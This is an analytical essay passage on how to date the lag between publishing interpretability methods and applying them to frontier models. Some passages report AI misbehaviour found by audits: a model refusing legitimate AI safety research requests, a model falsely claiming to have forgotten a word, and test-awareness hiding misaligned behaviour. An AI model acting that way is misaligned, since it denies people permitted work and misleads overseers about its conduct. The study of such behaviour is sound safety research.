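"Full coverage" here refers only to sites, and mainly to dictionaries that treat each site separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* has SAEs at three sites per layer, as well as transcoders. But its model page lists cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used on Haiku, for only the 270M and 1B models. For the larger models, the suite has crosscoders, which learn features from several layers together but cover only part of the residual stream. Haiku therefore has broader published coverage than Gemma 3 27B when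 measured by cross-layer transcoders, but narrower coverage when measured by separate dictionaries for each site.

Even with small models, researchers often apply a method to only a few layers. *Chessformer* (2026), a study of neural networks for chess, describes training a cross-layer transcoder on just two layers of its model because compute was limited and early checks suggested that those layers were the most interpretable. It also describes training SAEs and transcoders on middle layers as common practice. A rule requiring every layer would therefore exclude much of the ordinary use of these methods.

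### Local methods and whole-model methods

How much of the model a method must cover should depend on the method's purpose. For example, a team that trains a probe (a small classifier for one chosen property) at one layer of a frontier model to detect requests for malware has fully applied the method if the probe reliably catches them. Probes at other layers might improve accuracy, but the application is complete without them because a probe is meant to detect one property, not to decompose the model.

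A probe may need to read only a single site in the model, but testing it on a few prompts may not be enough. A probe that works on 50 handwritten requests might fail on disguised ones or raise false alarms about ordinary programming. The relevant coverage is therefore the range of inputs on which the probe works, and an end event for a probe should specify that range and the error rate.

An SAE has a wider purpose than a probe when researchers use it to decompose a model. Templeton and colleagues draw this contrast, noting that each probe may need its own dataset, whereas training an SAE once produces millions of features. They also built simple probes from the few examples they had used to find certain features. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions and mostly couldn't use them to change the model's behaviour as intended. They caution that this is weak evidence about probes trained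 on more data.

An SAE can also serve a local purpose, so the distinction depends on how a tool is used. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. Raising this one feature at one site to twice its maximum value was enough to make the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget.

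Studying one site in a model isn't enough to show that something is absent. To show that a model never represents a plan to deceive its users, researchers have to consider every place where it might do so and every feature their dictionary might have missed. An SAE that is adequate for finding an example of deception could therefore be inadequate for ruling it out.

The main objection to judging coverage by purpose is that authors could state a modest purpose and then claim a complete application. A good safeguard is to take the purpose from the method's first publication and judge the later application against it. If the original claim was that SAEs can find interpretable features in a language model, *Scaling Monosemanticity* is a complete application, because it does this in a larger model and one site is enough. It is only a partial application if the claim was that SAEs can decompose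 a model.

The eight-month lag treats covering one site as the same achievement in a one-layer model and a many-layer model, which seems wrong. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues applied an SAE to the only MLP in a one-layer transformer, so they covered every MLP in the model. The matching end event would cover every MLP in a large model, as the Haiku study did, rather than one layer's residual stream. Counting to the Haiku study increases the lag from 230 days to 540. This comparison is imperfect because the Haiku study used a transcoder rather than an SAE, and its model fails the default frontier rule.

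### One threshold or several dated milestones

Any required level of coverage is arguably arbitrary. Neither 65 percent of variance nor useful graphs on a quarter of prompts is a natural cutoff. Balas and Boren's 50 percent threshold in medicine had the same problem. A threshold for coverage is even harder to set, because coverage has four axes and the published figures are not on a common scale.

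This objection is right about fidelity, concepts and prompts. It is weaker for sites, where some boundaries need no numerical threshold: one site, the MLPs of every layer, and every layer and component. One can record the date of each instead of choosing among them, much as Hanney and colleagues did with their calibration points. The table gives the earliest known case for SAEs and transcoders together.

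| Milestone | Any commercial model | A model that passes the default frontier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Features from one site | Claude 3 Sonnet, May 21, 2024 | GPT-4, June 6, 2024 |
| Features for the MLPs of every layer | Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 27, 2025 | None known |
| Features for every layer and component | None known | None known |

For commercial models, moving from the first milestone to the second adds 310 days, more than the lag people usually quote. If a transcoder doesn't count as the same method as an SAE, the second row is empty as well.

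Dated milestones still require someone to choose which ones to list, and their order is clear only by the sites covered. GPT-4's SAE comes with a measure of lost performance that isn't directly comparable to the Haiku figures, while the Haiku study covers many more layers. Anyone who wants a single lag must also pick one row, but the reader can see that choice and make a different one. This is harder when an author has combined everything into "applied to a frontier model". Each date should also be listed with its fidelity figure, because otherwise a laboratory could reach the last milestone by training a very poor SAE at every site.

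No published study appears to have reached that milestone with a model that was at the frontier in 2025 or 2026. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) gives some indirect support for this. It draws on existing transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with at most 27 billion parameters, and its cross-layer transcoders are for models with about 1 and 2 billion. However, such a list mostly reflects what developers have released openly, and a company that had covered its best model might not release the result. The strict end event has therefore not been observed, but it may have happened.

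It may be some time before anyone observes a method covering a whole frontier model. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team that built the most complete open suites has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs. Compute is less of an obstacle than Templeton and colleagues' warning might suggest. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take more compute than training the model. Training an imperfect dictionary for every layer takes less compute than finding all the features, and Google DeepMind has done it for a 27B model.

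A rule that requires finding all the features might never be satisfied, since Templeton and colleagues did not know how many there were or how to tell when all had been found. They expected that finding them all would take much more efficient algorithms. If someone succeeds with such an algorithm, a strict reader may call it a new method, in which case the lag for the original SAE would still have no end date.

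## Use inside a laboratory before or without publication

A developer can use an interpretability method on its best model for months before outsiders hear about it. "First applied to a frontier model" can therefore refer to any of four events, which people often merge:

- A private run is the first time the method works on the model inside the developer.
- A published demonstration is a paper or article that reports such a result.
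- A pre-release assessment uses the method to help judge the safety of a model that is about to come out.
- Continuous use means that the method runs all the time on a deployed product, for example on every user's request.

A private run shows only that the method can work on a large model. For a pre-release assessment, the method must also produce useful results in the limited time before a launch, and for continuous use it must be efficient and reliable enough to run on ordinary traffic. The events need not happen in the order listed, and some may never happen for a given method.

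| End event | Evidence an outsider can have | What usually stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Private run | A later statement by the developer, or other dates that bound it | The date, and any earlier attempts |
| Published demonstration | The publication itself | How long before publication the method worked |
| Pre-release assessment | The developer's safety documents, and occasionally an outside evaluator's account | Whether the result affected the decision to release |
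| Continuous use | The developer's announcement | The start date, which models it covers, and whether it is still running |

Users can sometimes observe the effects of continuous use, such as blocked requests, but they can't tell whether a block came from a method that reads the model's activations or from an ordinary text filter.

### Bounding a private date

An outsider who doesn't know the date of a private run can often put limits on it. Researchers cannot study a model's final weights before those weights exist, and they cannot obtain a published result after publishing it. The developer must also have the final weights by the day it releases them:

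$$t_{\text{weights}}\le t_{\text{run}}\le t_{\text{publication}},\qquad t_{\text{weights}}\le t_{\text{release}}$$

Because of these limits, we can't tell whether the run came before or after the model's release. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet on March 4, 2024, and Templeton and colleagues published their results on May 21. They studied the exact model in production, so its weights existed by March 4. The weights could have existed well before that, since a developer normally tests a finished model before launching it. The study could therefore have taken more or less than the 78 days between release and publication.

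A model's release date is more useful for dating work by outside researchers than work by the developer's own staff. Outside researchers normally get access to a model only when it is released, so the release date is the earliest possible date for their run unless the developer gave them early access. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to score how well their descriptions of features fitted the text. As Anthropic staff, they could have done this before Opus was released, but an outside group normally could not.

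Templeton and colleagues' account gives a weaker limit in the other direction. They say that in October 2023 a major concern was that SAEs might not scale to the largest models, and that scaling them had been a priority since then. If that is accurate, the first success on Claude 3 Sonnet came 0 to 230 days after *Towards Monosemanticity* was published on October 4, 2023. This limit depends on the team's recollection, and it doesn't rule out earlier attempts that failed.

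Researchers may also have studied earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Templeton and colleagues mention that their method also works on the base model, the version of Claude 3 Sonnet before fine-tuning, but they don't say when they did that work. Since the base model came first, they could have successfully applied the method to an earlier version before the finished model existed.

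Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes an SAE that researchers trained on a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They then checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. The researchers therefore did at least some of the work of applying the SAE to the final model before that model was finished.

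A run on a checkpoint seems a fair end event if the same dictionary also works on the final weights, as it did here. A run on one from halfway through pretraining is harder to accept, because the model may have been far less capable then.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data included public internet text as of July 2025, so the final weights could not have existed before then. Anthropic published the system card in September, so it must have run its tests on the final weights within about three months.

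When both dates are uncertain, the lag has a range too. If the start event falls between $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the end event between $e_1$ and $e_2$, then

$$e_1-s_2\;\le\;\text{lag}\;\le\;e_2-s_1$$

The width of this range is the sum of the uncertainties in the two dates. If each date is uncertain by a month, the lag is uncertain by two months, which is a lot when the lag is only eight months.

### Interpretability in system cards

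In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, Anthropic writes that its evaluation tools included some from mechanistic interpretability "for the first time". It also describes the work as, "to our knowledge", the first pre-release white-box audit of a frontier language model. A white-box audit examines a model's internals as well as its behaviour.

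The claim about Anthropic's own tools is better supported than the claim about all frontier models, because the company knows what it did for earlier models. But it concerns a whole suite of tests, and there might be an earlier case if a brief look at a few features counts. Anthropic has little way of knowing what OpenAI or Google had done privately, so the claim about all frontier models can cover only disclosed audits.

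In the audit, researchers used the SAE to find the features whose activity had changed most between an early post-training snapshot and the final model. On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity had increased most. This suggested that the model had become more inclined to treat such tests as artificial. The researchers then suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and reran some of the tests. Misaligned behaviour sometimes became more common, though even in the worst case it was no more common than in Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.

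This result matters for a safety assessment because it affects how far the behavioural tests can be trusted. It is less clear that the result influenced the release. Anthropic deployed the model under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a choice it based on automated tests of dangerous capabilities. The card is good evidence for an end event defined as "interpretability formed part of a pre-release assessment", but "interpretability changed a release decision" would need stronger evidence.

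The Sonnet 4.5 system card came out sixteen months after *Scaling Monosemanticity*. That is twice the lag people usually quote for SAEs, but it includes any time during which Anthropic used SAEs in assessments without reporting it.

Anthropic used the tools in more varied ways in 2026. The February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using SAE features to investigate specific odd behaviors. One was the model's refusal of some legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. Features for harmful requests were already active on the user's text before the model began its reply, which suggested that it had misread the requests as harmful. The researchers also used an "activation oracle", which produces a written description of an activation. When the model answered English messages in another language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model switched to it.

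During the model's training, Anthropic also monitored features related to being tested. One class of these features activated for genuine reasons on about one in 1,000 reinforcement-learning transcripts. This monitoring is hard to assign to one of the four end events because it covered many transcripts but no users. It seems best to count it as part of the pre-release assessment, since the model had not yet been deployed.

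Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated April 7. An outside summary of the card's methods, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes an SAE trained about two-thirds of the way through the model, again on a post-training snapshot, and lists features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion, among others. This model also shows a weakness in using release dates as bounds, because Anthropic at first gave it only to cybersecurity firms, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Claude Mythos*. The work the card describes must still have been done by the card's date. But under a rule that counts a model only from the day the public can use it, an application to Anthropic's most capable model that April would not have marked the end of a lag.

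Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated June 9. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one new model, with Fable 5 for general use. If researchers apply a method to only one configuration, a reader has to decide whether that counts as applying it to the other.

Outside testing could make a developer's claims about interpretability easier to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, covers pre-deployment evaluations in several areas and reports that external test results matched the company's conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as one of the outside testers. But agreement about a model's research ability is not evidence of an interpretability result. To confirm such a result, evaluators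 would need to inspect the model's activations, or at least the developer's records.

System cards can also change after publication. Anthropic lists its corrections at the front, which makes its cards better evidence than a page that is edited without notice. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, it removed a quotation attributed to that model because the words had come from Claude Opus 4.6. A similar mistake about an interpretability result would assign the end event to the wrong model, so anyone dating an application from a card should record which edition they used.

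### Probes in Gemini

The clearest public case of continuous use involves probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes training probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

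The study also illustrates why a successful demonstration may not be ready for continuous use. Probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones, which are common in production. A simple probe scores each token and takes the average, so a short harmful passage in a long document barely affects the result. Kramár and colleagues introduced a type called MultiMax, which uses the highest-scoring tokens instead:

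$$f_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^{\top}x_j,\qquad f_{\text{MultiMax}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\;v_h^{\top}y_j$$

$x_j$ is the activation vector for token $j$ out of $n$, and $y_j$ is the same vector after a small network has processed it. The vectors $w$ and $v_h$ are learned, and each of the $H$ "heads" can detect a different sign of an attack. If 100 tokens of a 100,000-token document contain the attack, they make up 0.1 percent of the average, but any one of them can set the maximum.

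The best probes performed about as well as a full language model checking each request, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8 percent of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further. The probes remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted their requests to evade them.

Kramár and colleagues write that these findings "informed" the deployment of misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They call the deployment recent, so the end event had happened by January 2026, but its exact date is unclear. Their wording also leaves open whether the deployed probes are the ones the study tested, and whether they run on Gemini 2.5 Flash or on other Gemini models. An outsider can reasonably record "probes in continuous use on Gemini, by January 2026", but anything more specific would be a guess.

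Linear probes were first published much earlier. Kramár and colleagues credit them to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, so the lag from publication to continuous use is at most about ten years. It could be much shorter for a reader who considers MultiMax a new method. The lag is also weak evidence of when developers first ran probes on a frontier model, since that takes far less engineering than continuous use.

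### A method in use before its publication

Unpublished work can also make the start event too late. The clearest example is the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method on May 7, 2026. It uses two copies of the model under study, one that learns to describe an activation in words and another that learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

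Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic used the method in its pre-deployment audit of Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February. The first known use on a large production model therefore came at least 68 days before the method's publication. If Opus 4.6 counts as a frontier model, the lag from publication to first known use is negative.

A method with a negative lag may still have been used on smaller models first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied theirs to two smaller models, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, as well as to Opus 4.6. If they used the smaller models first, the time from small model to large was positive, but outsiders cannot calculate it. The lag is zero if only public disclosures count, because the same paper introduced the method and disclosed its use on Opus 4.6.

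The February card might change even the lag calculated from public evidence. Its "activation oracle" also turned activations into text, and may be the same tool as the method published in May. If so, the public learned of the application in February and got a full description of the method in May, which makes the lag negative. This order is possible because a short statement can establish that somebody used a method, but publishing the method requires explaining how it works.

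The same bias affects methods that started outside the large companies. The April 2023 slides on SAEs, for example, reported work done mainly in January and February. As with the choice of publication date, a delay in reporting the method shortens the measured lag, while a delay in reporting its first application to a frontier model lengthens it.

The 230 days between Anthropic's two SAE papers could be longer or shorter than the private lag between the results themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small-model result was 90 days old when it was published and the Claude 3 Sonnet result was 60 days old. The private lag would then be 260 days. Secrecy makes the public lag too long only if the second result waited longer for publication than the first.

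The delay before publication may differ between small research models and frontier models. Templeton and colleagues left out the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on some plots, for both safety and competitive reasons. A small research model raises fewer such concerns, so results on it should be quicker to clear for publication. But a team may hold back a small-scale result until it has something more impressive to publish with it, as may have happened with natural language autoencoders.

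### Public evidence or the developer's word

One approach is to count only public evidence. Anyone can then check the dates, and two people who apply the same rules should get the same lag. But the lag then reflects how much a developer discloses as well as its technical progress. If a company begins to report interpretability work that it used to keep private, its lags will seem to shorten even if its research has not changed.

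Publishing schedules add to this problem. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). If a new use of a method occurs at a random time and must wait for the next risk report, the average wait is half the interval, or about six weeks to three months. That could account for a fifth to more than a third of a 230-day lag. Anthropic says it now wants to publish more standalone reports between these documents, which could shorten the wait.

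Some information about internal use stays private. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on redactions, unreleased models and the review before a model's internal deployment. One section title refers to a "Model 2". If Anthropic first applied a method to a model without a public name, outsiders would struggle to establish whether that model was frontier, let alone when its weights were finished.

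The opposite position is to count internal use whenever a developer reports it. This comes closer than a publication date to the event most people have in mind, which is the method working on the model. For natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's own report is the only evidence that it was using the method by February. The main problem is that such evidence usually comes from a company with an interest in seeming early. A company that published second could claim to have used the method privately for a year, and outsiders could not easily disprove it.

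The blogger thezvi, writing about Claude Mythos Preview in general, admits to "taking Anthropic's word for all of this". The reasons given are sensible: the company had publicly identified numerous software bugs, and large technology and security firms were cooperating with it. Dates for interpretability work rarely have such support, because no partner company would notice if a private run had taken place in March instead of January.

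Counting internal use also favours developers that disclose more. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi found OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. This judgement was about the cards as a whole, not interpretability, but it suggests why comparing companies could mislead. If two developers first ran SAEs on their best models on the same day and only one ever disclosed it, that developer would get a short lag and the other a censored lag. Public evidence has this bias too, but accepting private dates enlarges it, because the developer that discloses more can also move its own date earlier.

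Public evidence seems the better basis for the main figure, as long as the figure is labelled as the time between two public disclosures. A private date can accompany it as a range, with the developer named as the source. As with publication dates, both ends of an interval should be the same kind of date, unless the purpose is to show the delay between use and publication.

A laboratory could make the date of unpublished work much easier to check without revealing the work. It could write a short record of a result and publish only the record's cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the text that practically no other text would produce. When the laboratory later released the record, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the text had existed on the earlier date. This would stop a laboratory from inventing an early date after a competitor had published, but it would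 not prove that the result was correct or that the experiment took place.

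## One method's lag under different rules

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have seven dated events that could mark the start of the lag and four that could mark its end. The 28 possible pairs give lags ranging from two weeks to about four and a half years.

Each lag counts the days after the start date, up to and including the end date. The figure people usually quote runs from October 4, 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*, to May 21, 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*:

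$$27+30+31+31+29+31+30+21=230$$

The first term is the rest of October, the last is the 21 days of May, and the others are the full months in between, with 29 days for February because 2024 was a leap year. An earlier start date adds the extra days to this total. Cunningham and colleagues posted their preprint on September 15, 2023, 19 days before *Towards Monosemanticity*, which makes the lag 249 days. The forum report by Sharkey and colleagues appeared 276 days before that, on December 13, 2022, which makes it 525 days. Yun and colleagues posted their preprint another 624 days earlier, on March 29, 2021, which makes it 1,149 days.

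The grid gives all the lags in days.

| Start event | Claude 3 Sonnet, one site (May 21, 2024) | GPT-4, one site (June 6, 2024) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, MLPs of every layer (March 27, 2025) | SAE in a pre-release assessment (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, preprint (March 29, 2021) | 1,149 | 1,165 | 1,459 | 1,617–1,646 |
| Sharkey and colleagues, forum report (December 13, 2022) | 525 | 541 | 835 | 993–1,022 |
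| Sharkey and colleagues, slides (April 30, 2023) | 387 | 403 | 697 | 855–884 |
| Hoagy Cunningham, forum post (July 17, 2023) | 309 | 325 | 619 | 777–806 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, preprint (September 15, 2023) | 249 | 265 | 559 | 717–746 |
| Bricken and colleagues, web article (October 4, 2023) | 230 | 246 | 540 | 698–727 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, ICLR 2024 (May 7, 2024) | 14 | 30 | 324 | 482–511 |

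The last column refers to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first documented pre-release assessment that used SAE features. The ranges in that column allow for any day in September 2025.

A further column, for features at every layer and component of a frontier model, would have no lags, because no published case is known. By October 7, 2026, 1,099 days had passed since *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared. Recording the lag as "more than 1,099 days" would be wrong without a thorough search up to that date, so "none known" is the safer entry.

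### How firm the dates are

Most of these dates are accurate to within a day. The most important end event, the publication of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, is also supported by evidence from outside Anthropic, since the programmer Simon Willison (2024) linked to the paper on his blog on May 21, 2024. The forum's software recorded when the December 2022 report was posted. A page for another post from that week, *Paper: Constitutional AI* (2022), lists the report at 15:41 UTC on December 13.

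Time zones can move a date by a day. Hoagy Cunningham's post went up at 1:41 UTC on July 17, 2023, when it was still July 16 in the United States. Gao and colleagues gave their talk on their GPT-4 paper at ICLR 2025 in Singapore on April 25, local time, but the conference website lists it under April 24, Pacific time. A one-day error makes no practical difference to a lag of 525 days.

The ICLR 2024 paper has the least exact date of any start event. Its proceedings page gives only the year, and the conference ran from May 7 to May 11. The grid uses the opening day. Using the closing day would shorten the lag from 14 days to 10.

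The forum also has candidates that the grid leaves out. For example, the title of a post from July 5, 2023 tentatively claims more than 600 monosemantic features in a small language model. Counting from that post, the lag to Claude 3 Sonnet is 321 days. The choice between this post and the July 17 one matters little because they appeared only 12 days apart.

### Changing one choice at a time

Each row of the table changes one choice behind the usual 230-day lag, and the rows are ordered by how much the result changes. A month here is 30.4 days.

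| Choice | Alternative | Lag in days | Change in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method | Accept dictionary learning without an encoder | 1,149 | +30.2 |
| Publication date | Date *Scaling Monosemanticity* by its preprint | 967 | +24.2 |
| Kind of use | Require a pre-release assessment | 698–727 | +15.4 to +16.3 |
| Coverage | Require the MLPs of every layer | 540 | +10.2 |
| Same method | Accept a success on synthetic data | 525 | +9.7 |
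| Unpublished use | End at the private run on Claude 3 Sonnet | 0–230 | −7.6 to 0 |
| Publication date | Start from the ICLR 2024 paper | 14 | −7.1 |
| Same method | Accept the first recognisable features, without a baseline | 387 | +5.2 |
| Same method | Start from another team's preprint | 249 | +0.6 |
| Frontier model | Require a model that passes the default rule | 246 | +0.5 |

The choice of which earlier work counts as the same method can change the lag more than any other decision, but it can also have some of the smallest effects. Starting from the preprint by Cunningham and colleagues instead of *Towards Monosemanticity* adds less than three weeks. Counting the work of Yun and colleagues adds two and a half years, and going back to Olshausen and Field's work on photographs would add more than 26.

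The two alternatives at the top are also the easiest to argue against. Yun and colleagues used no encoder and had a different purpose, and the 2026 preprint of *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes work that had been public for two years. If both alternatives are excluded, the largest remaining change comes from requiring a different kind of use. This seems right, because including a method in a safety assessment is a bigger step than publishing a demonstration and should take longer.

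The frontier rule changes the lag least, which is surprising given how much people disagree about which models qualify. Claude 3 Sonnet fails the default rule, and readers at the time could see that it wasn't Anthropic's best model. Willison described it as the midpoint between the inexpensive Haiku and the "GPT-4-class Opus". Excluding it adds only 16 days to the lag because OpenAI happened to publish its GPT-4 results soon after the Sonnet results.

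If OpenAI had kept those results private until Gao and colleagues presented them at ICLR 2025, the same rule would have added 339 days, unless another team had published a qualifying study first. The frontier rule would then have ranked fourth in the table, just ahead of the coverage rule. Even with the real dates, a stricter frontier rule that required the model to hold the record when the study appeared would exclude both Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and the lag would have no known end.

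### When effects add and when they do not

A method's first publication is the earliest document that meets every condition for a start event, and its first application is the earliest that meets every condition for an end event. If $S$ is the set of documents that could start the lag and $E$ the set that could end it, then

$$t_{\text{start}}=\min_{i\in S} t_i,\qquad t_{\text{end}}=\min_{j\in E} t_j$$

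The effects of two choices add exactly if one changes only $S$ and the other changes only $E$. Starting from the December 2022 report adds 295 days to the usual 230, and ending with GPT-4 adds 16. Doing both gives 230 + 295 + 16 = 541 days, which matches the grid.

When two choices affect the same set, their effects may not add. Suppose that only papers on arXiv count as publications. Templeton and colleagues posted *Scaling Monosemanticity* there on May 28, 2026, 737 days after the web article. Gao and colleagues had posted their GPT-4 paper there on June 6, 2024, so it becomes the first application. The lag, counted from the preprint by Cunningham and colleagues, rises by only 16 days, from 249 to 265.

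More generally, suppose a dating rule delays the earliest end event by $\delta$ days, and the next document that qualifies appeared $g$ days after the earliest one. If the rule doesn't move that next document, the lag grows by

$$\Delta=\min(\delta,\,g)$$

For SAEs, this is 16 days, the smaller of 737 and 16. If no other paper could have taken its place, all 737 days would have counted toward the lag, making it 986 days.

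The start event also needs to be checked against the arXiv-only rule. If the lag starts from a preprint with or without the rule, the rule adds only 16 days. If the lag would otherwise start from the slides of April 30, 2023, the rule excludes them and moves the start 138 days later, to the preprint by Cunningham and colleagues. The lag then falls from 387 days to 265, even though the rule also makes the end event later. Whether *Towards Monosemanticity* is also on arXiv doesn't affect the start date, because Cunningham and colleagues posted their preprint before the web article appeared.

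The replacement also gives the arXiv-only rule and the frontier rule the same effect. Each excludes the web article on Claude 3 Sonnet and leaves the GPT-4 paper, which adds 16 days. Using both rules together still adds only 16 days.

Other pairs of requirements have a larger combined effect than their separate effects suggest. Requiring a study to cover the MLPs of every layer adds 310 days to the lag, because Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku becomes the end event. Requiring a frontier model adds 16 days. Adding both increases would give a lag of 556 days, but the lag under both requirements has no known end, because Claude 3.5 Haiku fails the default frontier rule and no other known study covers the MLPs of every layer in a model that passes.

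Some choices affect the lag only in combination with others. The GPT-4 paper used a TopK SAE, which some strict readers would call a different method from the one in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Excluding the GPT-4 paper for that reason doesn't change the lag to Claude 3 Sonnet, because *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a web article, came first. Under an arXiv-only rule, however, the web article doesn't count, so excluding the GPT-4 paper as well lengthens the lag from the preprint by Cunningham and colleagues by 721 days, from 265 to 986, unless another paper on a comparable model reached arXiv in between.

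The rules for choosing the start date can also interact. Cunningham and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR 235 days after posting the preprint, while Yun and colleagues published theirs in workshop proceedings on June 10, 2021, 73 days after the preprint. Starting from the proceedings version therefore shortens the lag by 235 days if Yun and colleagues' work is excluded and by 73 days if it is counted. Adding the separate effects of counting their work and starting from the proceedings version to the 249-day lag gives 914 days, but the correct lag under both rules is 1,076 days.

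### Which dating errors matter most

The formula for a replaced end event also shows which dates most need checking. A date that is too late distorts the lag most when only one known study qualifies, and little when a similar study appeared soon afterwards, as with the preprint of *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

Only the Claude 3.5 Haiku study supplies the end event in its column, so dating it a year late would lengthen every lag there by a year. An oversight would matter less in the pre-release column, because someone who missed the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably find the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which also describes using SAE features. That card came out in February 2026, so the lag would be about five months too long.

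Having another study does not limit the error when the first one is dated too early. If *Scaling Monosemanticity* were dated 60 days too early, the lag would be 60 days too short. The same error in the later GPT-4 paper would date it to April 7, 2024, ahead of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and shorten the lag by 44 days.

Anyone building a list of lags could therefore record the second qualifying study next to the first. For SAEs on a large commercial model, the second came only 16 days later, which limits the error if the first date is too late or the first study doesn't qualify.

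### Which lags answer a question

The 230 days between *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* are a reasonable measure of how fast one team scaled up its own method in published work. Of the 26 people who wrote the later paper, 12 had also written the earlier one, and both dates come from web articles on the same site. However, the later paper covered much less of its model than the earlier one did.

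The December 2022 report is a better starting point for measuring how long the idea took to reach large models. Counting from that report, the lag is 525 days to a commercial model and 541 days to one that passes the frontier rule. Researchers spent part of this time establishing that SAEs worked on trained models at all. Sharkey and colleagues had found weak evidence of more than 100,000 features in a model whose residual stream held 256 numbers, and they based their warning about the method's cost on that estimate. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many people seemed to read too much into it. If the estimate discouraged anyone from trying the method, some of the lag was due to pessimism about cost rather than the difficulty of the work.

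Once the method had worked on a small trained model, scaling it up to a frontier model took 403 days, or just over 13 months. This lag runs from the slides of April 30, 2023 to the GPT-4 paper, the best pair for this comparison because they satisfy the default rules for the same method and for a frontier model. The lag falls to 325 days if the small-model result must include a comparison with neurons. Both figures are longer than the commonly quoted eight months, mainly because they start from the first team to get results rather than from Anthropic's paper.

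The pre-release column comes closest to measuring how long SAEs took to inform a release decision. Counting from the April 2023 slides, SAE features became part of an assessment after 855 to 884 days, or about 28 to 29 months. Anthropic did not show that the features affected its decision to release the model, so the lag to a decision that depended on them could be much longer.

Several other cells combine mismatched rules. The whole bottom row starts from a peer-reviewed paper but ends with work that didn't need peer review. Using conference papers at both ends is consistent and gives 353 days, from the opening of ICLR 2024 to the talk by Gao and colleagues at ICLR 2025. But this is a poor measure of how fast the research went, because ICLR takes place once a year and any lag between papers at successive meetings will be about a year. The preprints of the same two papers are 265 days apart.

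The 967-day lag in the second table has the opposite problem. It runs from a web article to a preprint of work that was already on the web, so it includes the time Anthropic waited to post the paper on arXiv as well as the time the research took.

The top row gives the lag for dictionary learning in general only if the end event follows the same broad rule. A reader who counts the method of Yun and colleagues, which has no encoder, as dictionary learning should also count a study that applies a method without an encoder to a large model. Reporting 1,149 days as the lag for dictionary learning therefore requires first looking for such studies from before May 2024.

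The Claude 3.5 Haiku column raises a similar issue because that study used a cross-layer transcoder rather than an SAE. Measuring the lag from the first successful SAE to this transcoder requires a definition of the method that covers both. "Sparse dictionaries trained on a transformer's activations" covers both, but it also includes the earlier work of Yun and colleagues. Counting from that work, the lag to a commercial model with features for the MLPs of every layer is 1,459 days, rather than the 697 days counted from the April 2023 slides. The 697-day figure would be justified if the author stated a definition that requires an encoder but allows it to predict a different part of the model.

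## Comparing and averaging lags over several methods

People use lags to compare interpretability methods and to estimate a typical lag for the field. Both uses assume that the rules for choosing the two dates change only the size of a lag. If the rules can also change which method looks fastest, a ranking means little without the rules used to produce it. Influence functions and the logit lens are a good test of this assumption because they work differently from SAEs and from each other.

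### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training text had counted slightly more. Let $f(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives a certain reply, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the model's loss on a training text $z$. As the weight of $z$ in training rises, $f$ changes at the rate

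$$-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction in which the loss on $z$ changes fastest. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place. The gradient on the left converts the shift in parameters into a change in the reply. The main obstacle is the size of $H$, which would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters.

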